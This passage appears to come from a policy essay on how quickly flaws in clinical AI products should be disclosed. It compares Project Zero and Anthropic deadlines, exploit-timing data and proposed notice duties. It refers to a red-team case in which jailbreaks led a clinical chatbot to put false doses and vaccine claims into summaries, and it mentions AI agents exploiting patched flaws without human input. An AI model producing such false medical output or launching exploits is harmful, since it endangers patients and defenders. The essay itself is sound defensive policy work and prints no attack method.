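In November 2026, two prominent finders of software flaws decided that 90 days was too long to wait before publishing a flaw. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced that Project Zero would cut the time between reporting a vulnerability and publishing it to 60 days from February 2, 2027, and to 30 days from January 3, 2028. The team also stopped allowing users an extra 30 days to install a patch, because attackers with AI can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately.

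Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that the disclosure deadline would fall from 90 days to 30 for high-severity and critical vulnerabilities and to 45 for the rest, starting with reports made on January 1, 2027. The deadline remains seven days if someone is already exploiting the flaw. Anthropic's main reason is that different finders now come across the same vulnerability more often. It will still agree on a longer schedule for software that is hard to update, which would probably include a heart implant but usually not a chatbot that runs on its maker's own servers.

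These policies govern when someone who finds a flaw publishes it, and don't require the maker to write to users or patients. They still matter for clinical AI, because a maker that wants to tell its users first will soon have about a month to do so.

### How quickly attackers use a flaw

Attackers began exploiting vulnerabilities an average of seven days before a patch was available, according to Google Cloud's announcement of its M-Trends 2026 report. In 2018, the average was 63 days after a patch was available, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

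Attackers are also quicker to use flaws that are already public. The US government keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* reports that the median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on that list fell from 8.5 days to five. The security company Rapid7, which produced those figures, also counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 the year before. By the third quarter of 2026, 71% of exploitation was starting within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

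It is harder to say how much of this is due to AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that the group counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The group's analysts think attackers may find it easier to use AI to turn patches and announcements into attacks than to discover unknown flaws. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that one attack framework exploited patched flaws without human input.

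Other figures suggest a smaller role for AI. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI appeared in only 8% of the incidents Rapid7 tracked. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that attackers had exploited just 1% of the vulnerabilities AI had discovered. The fall from 63 days also began long before AI models were much use to hackers.

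Whatever the cause, repairs have not kept up. Poireault (2026) reports in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* that vulnerabilities attackers are known to be exploiting take a median of 87 days to patch.

All these figures describe ordinary software, so they apply most directly to the websites and servers around a clinical AI model, such as the chatbot site that exposed a thousand conversations. AI can hardly speed up an attack that uses a published jailbreak, because anyone who reads the text can paste it into the chatbot.

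### Does publishing a jailbreak arm attackers?

Publishing a flaw helps attackers if the publication includes the text of a working attack, as Mindgard's post on Doctronic did. A warning can leave out the method. Doctronic's doctors needed to know only that a summary might contain a false dose and that they should check the dose against another source.

Researchers can withhold the method and still let others check their work. The public materials for *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses in language-model systems, omit the riskiest details, and only the affected companies and peer reviewers can get the full transcripts. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* argues for releasing code when appropriate, because attackers will find time to recreate an attack anyway, while defenders are short of time. For a flaw in one clinical product, though, a private report gives the method to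 the defender who needs it most.

Project Zero has also tried giving early notice without technical details. Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) describes a policy under which the team began publishing the maker, the product and the disclosure deadline within a week of reporting a flaw. A hospital that saw such a notice would know to ask its supplier questions, though it wouldn't know what to check.

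AI has made even this much disclosure riskier. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw before the public patch was available, "just by knowing roughly what it was about". If a rough idea of a flaw is enough to find it, describing the flaw's effect could help attackers work out how to exploit it.

This is a serious objection, but the developer was writing about open-source software, whose code an agent can read. The code of a clinical chatbot is usually private, so an agent would have to try one prompt after another, and the deployer might notice and block it. The objection also weakens the case for silence, because an agent that can find a flaw from a rumor may soon find it without one. A deployer can reduce the danger by adding a temporary filter or switching off the affected feature before sending the notice. If it can do neither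 within a few days, doctors still need to know that the summaries may be false.

### When should the clock start?

The FDA counts its deadline from the day the manufacturer learns of the vulnerability. That works for an implant, which usually has one manufacturer, but a model supplier, a deployer and a hospital may learn of an AI flaw on different days. Suppose the supplier learns of a flaw on March 1 and takes 30 days to tell the deployer. If the deployer then takes 30 days to tell the hospital, and the hospital takes 30 days to tell its doctors, each has met a 30-day deadline, but the doctors don't hear until May 30.

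A single clock that started for everyone on March 1 would prevent this, but it would hold the deployer responsible for weeks in which it knew nothing. Starting each organization's clock when it learns of the flaw, and giving the supplier only a few days to pass on the news, would be fairer. The supplier can write to its customers before it works out which patients are at risk.

An organization should count as having learned of a flaw when it receives a report detailed enough to check. If the deadline were counted from the day the organization confirmed the flaw, a slow investigation would postpone it. Doctronic's deadline would therefore be counted from January 23, when an employee received the findings, even if no engineer read them for another week.

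Those who find flaws can cause delay too. Mindgard discovered the flaws on January 9 but didn't contact Doctronic for two weeks. If it had followed the 48-hour practice in *PrompTrend*, the disclosure period would have started by January 11.

Systematic errors often have no such clear date. The time allowed for telling users could start when someone responsible for the tool has good reason to think that several errors share a cause. If a hospital sees the pattern first, it should warn its own staff immediately and tell the deployer, since other hospitals may have the same problem.

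### Four possible rules

A regulator or company could require notice as soon as someone discovers a flaw, when a fix is ready, by a fixed deadline, or by a deadline that depends on the flaw's severity and any signs of exploitation. The table shows how each rule would apply to a jailbreak confined to one session, an altered clinical note and a systematic error.

| Rule | Jailbreak in one session | Altered clinical note | Systematic error |
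|---|---|---|---|
| Notice at discovery | Worries users who have nothing to do and may attract imitators | Doctors can start checking at once, before anyone knows which patients are affected | Doctors can start checking at once, though the first description may be wrong |
| Notice at fix | Works well if the fix is quick and holds | Doctors may rely on false entries until then | Errors accumulate until then |
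| Fixed 30-day deadline | Allows time for a repair | Too slow if a patient is taking a wrong dose | Allows up to a month of further errors |
| Deadline set by severity and exploitation | Low priority, so users aren't bothered | High priority, especially if the logs show a real case | May wrongly get low priority because nobody is exploiting it |

Telling users when a flaw is discovered is best for doctors who can check a note, but it would produce many warnings about flaws that put no other patient at risk. Telling users when a flaw is fixed requires deciding what counts as a fix. Mindgard may not accept a repair that users can easily get around by rewording a prompt, and by that standard some jailbreaks might never be fixed. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero often had to contact a maker several times to agree on whether a flaw was fixed. Under its new policy, the team publishes on schedule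 whether or not the flaw has been fixed.

A fixed deadline avoids that argument and is easy to enforce. But makers warned Project Zero that a very strict deadline could lead them to fix a minor flaw before a more serious one that had no deadline. They also said that companies unable to meet it might stop trying, which is partly why Project Zero is shortening its deadline in stages.

Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect how soon it is disclosed. Anthropic allows less time for more serious flaws. Silvanovich objects that severity affects how much damage a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. That is a good argument about when to publish technical details. But the purpose of notifying clinicians and patients is to let them protect themselves, and they lose more by waiting when the possible harm is worse.

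Severity ratings are unreliable because the maker usually assigns them, and Medtronic's first rating of its programmer flaw in 2018 was too mild. Signs of exploitation are also unreliable, because someone has to notice them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident in the prescription pilot. This is mildly reassuring, but a patient who received the wrong treatment because of a false note might not know there was anything to report.

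A simpler test is whether the false output can reach a medical record or affect someone's treatment. Makers would find it harder to skew the answer than to skew a severity score, and the test works with or without an attacker. The deadlines below combine this test with existing time limits, but they are only a proposal that no regulator has adopted. Each would run from the day the organization learned of the flaw.

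| Who would have the duty | Proposed deadline | What it would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | 3 days | Tell every deployer that uses the affected model |
| Deployer | 7 days, or 24 hours if the flaw has already affected a real patient's record or treatment | Tell clinicians what to check if false output can reach a record or treatment |
| Hospital or clinic | As soon as it identifies the patients, and within 30 days | Tell patients whose records or treatment the flaw may have affected |
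| Deployer | 30 days | Describe other jailbreaks on a public page, without the method |

If a product has no clinician, the deployer would have to tell patients itself. Someone who may be taking a wrong dose should hear the same day, even if the hospital hasn't finished its search. The seven days match Anthropic's limit for vulnerabilities under attack, the 24 hours match Utah's limit for reporting severe adverse events in some pilots, and the 30 days match the FDA's limit for telling users. The three days for suppliers are a rough estimate of the time needed to identify and write to the affected customers.

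Under this proposal, Doctronic would have had to warn its doctors about false summaries by January 30, more than a month before Mindgard published, and post a public entry about the false vaccine claims by February 22.

Seven days may not be enough to confirm a flaw, so some early notices would be wrong. In 2021 the FDA recommended updating a notice as the risk changes, and a deployer could do the same. A false alarm would mean a few days of extra checking for doctors, which is reasonable if it happens only once or twice a year.
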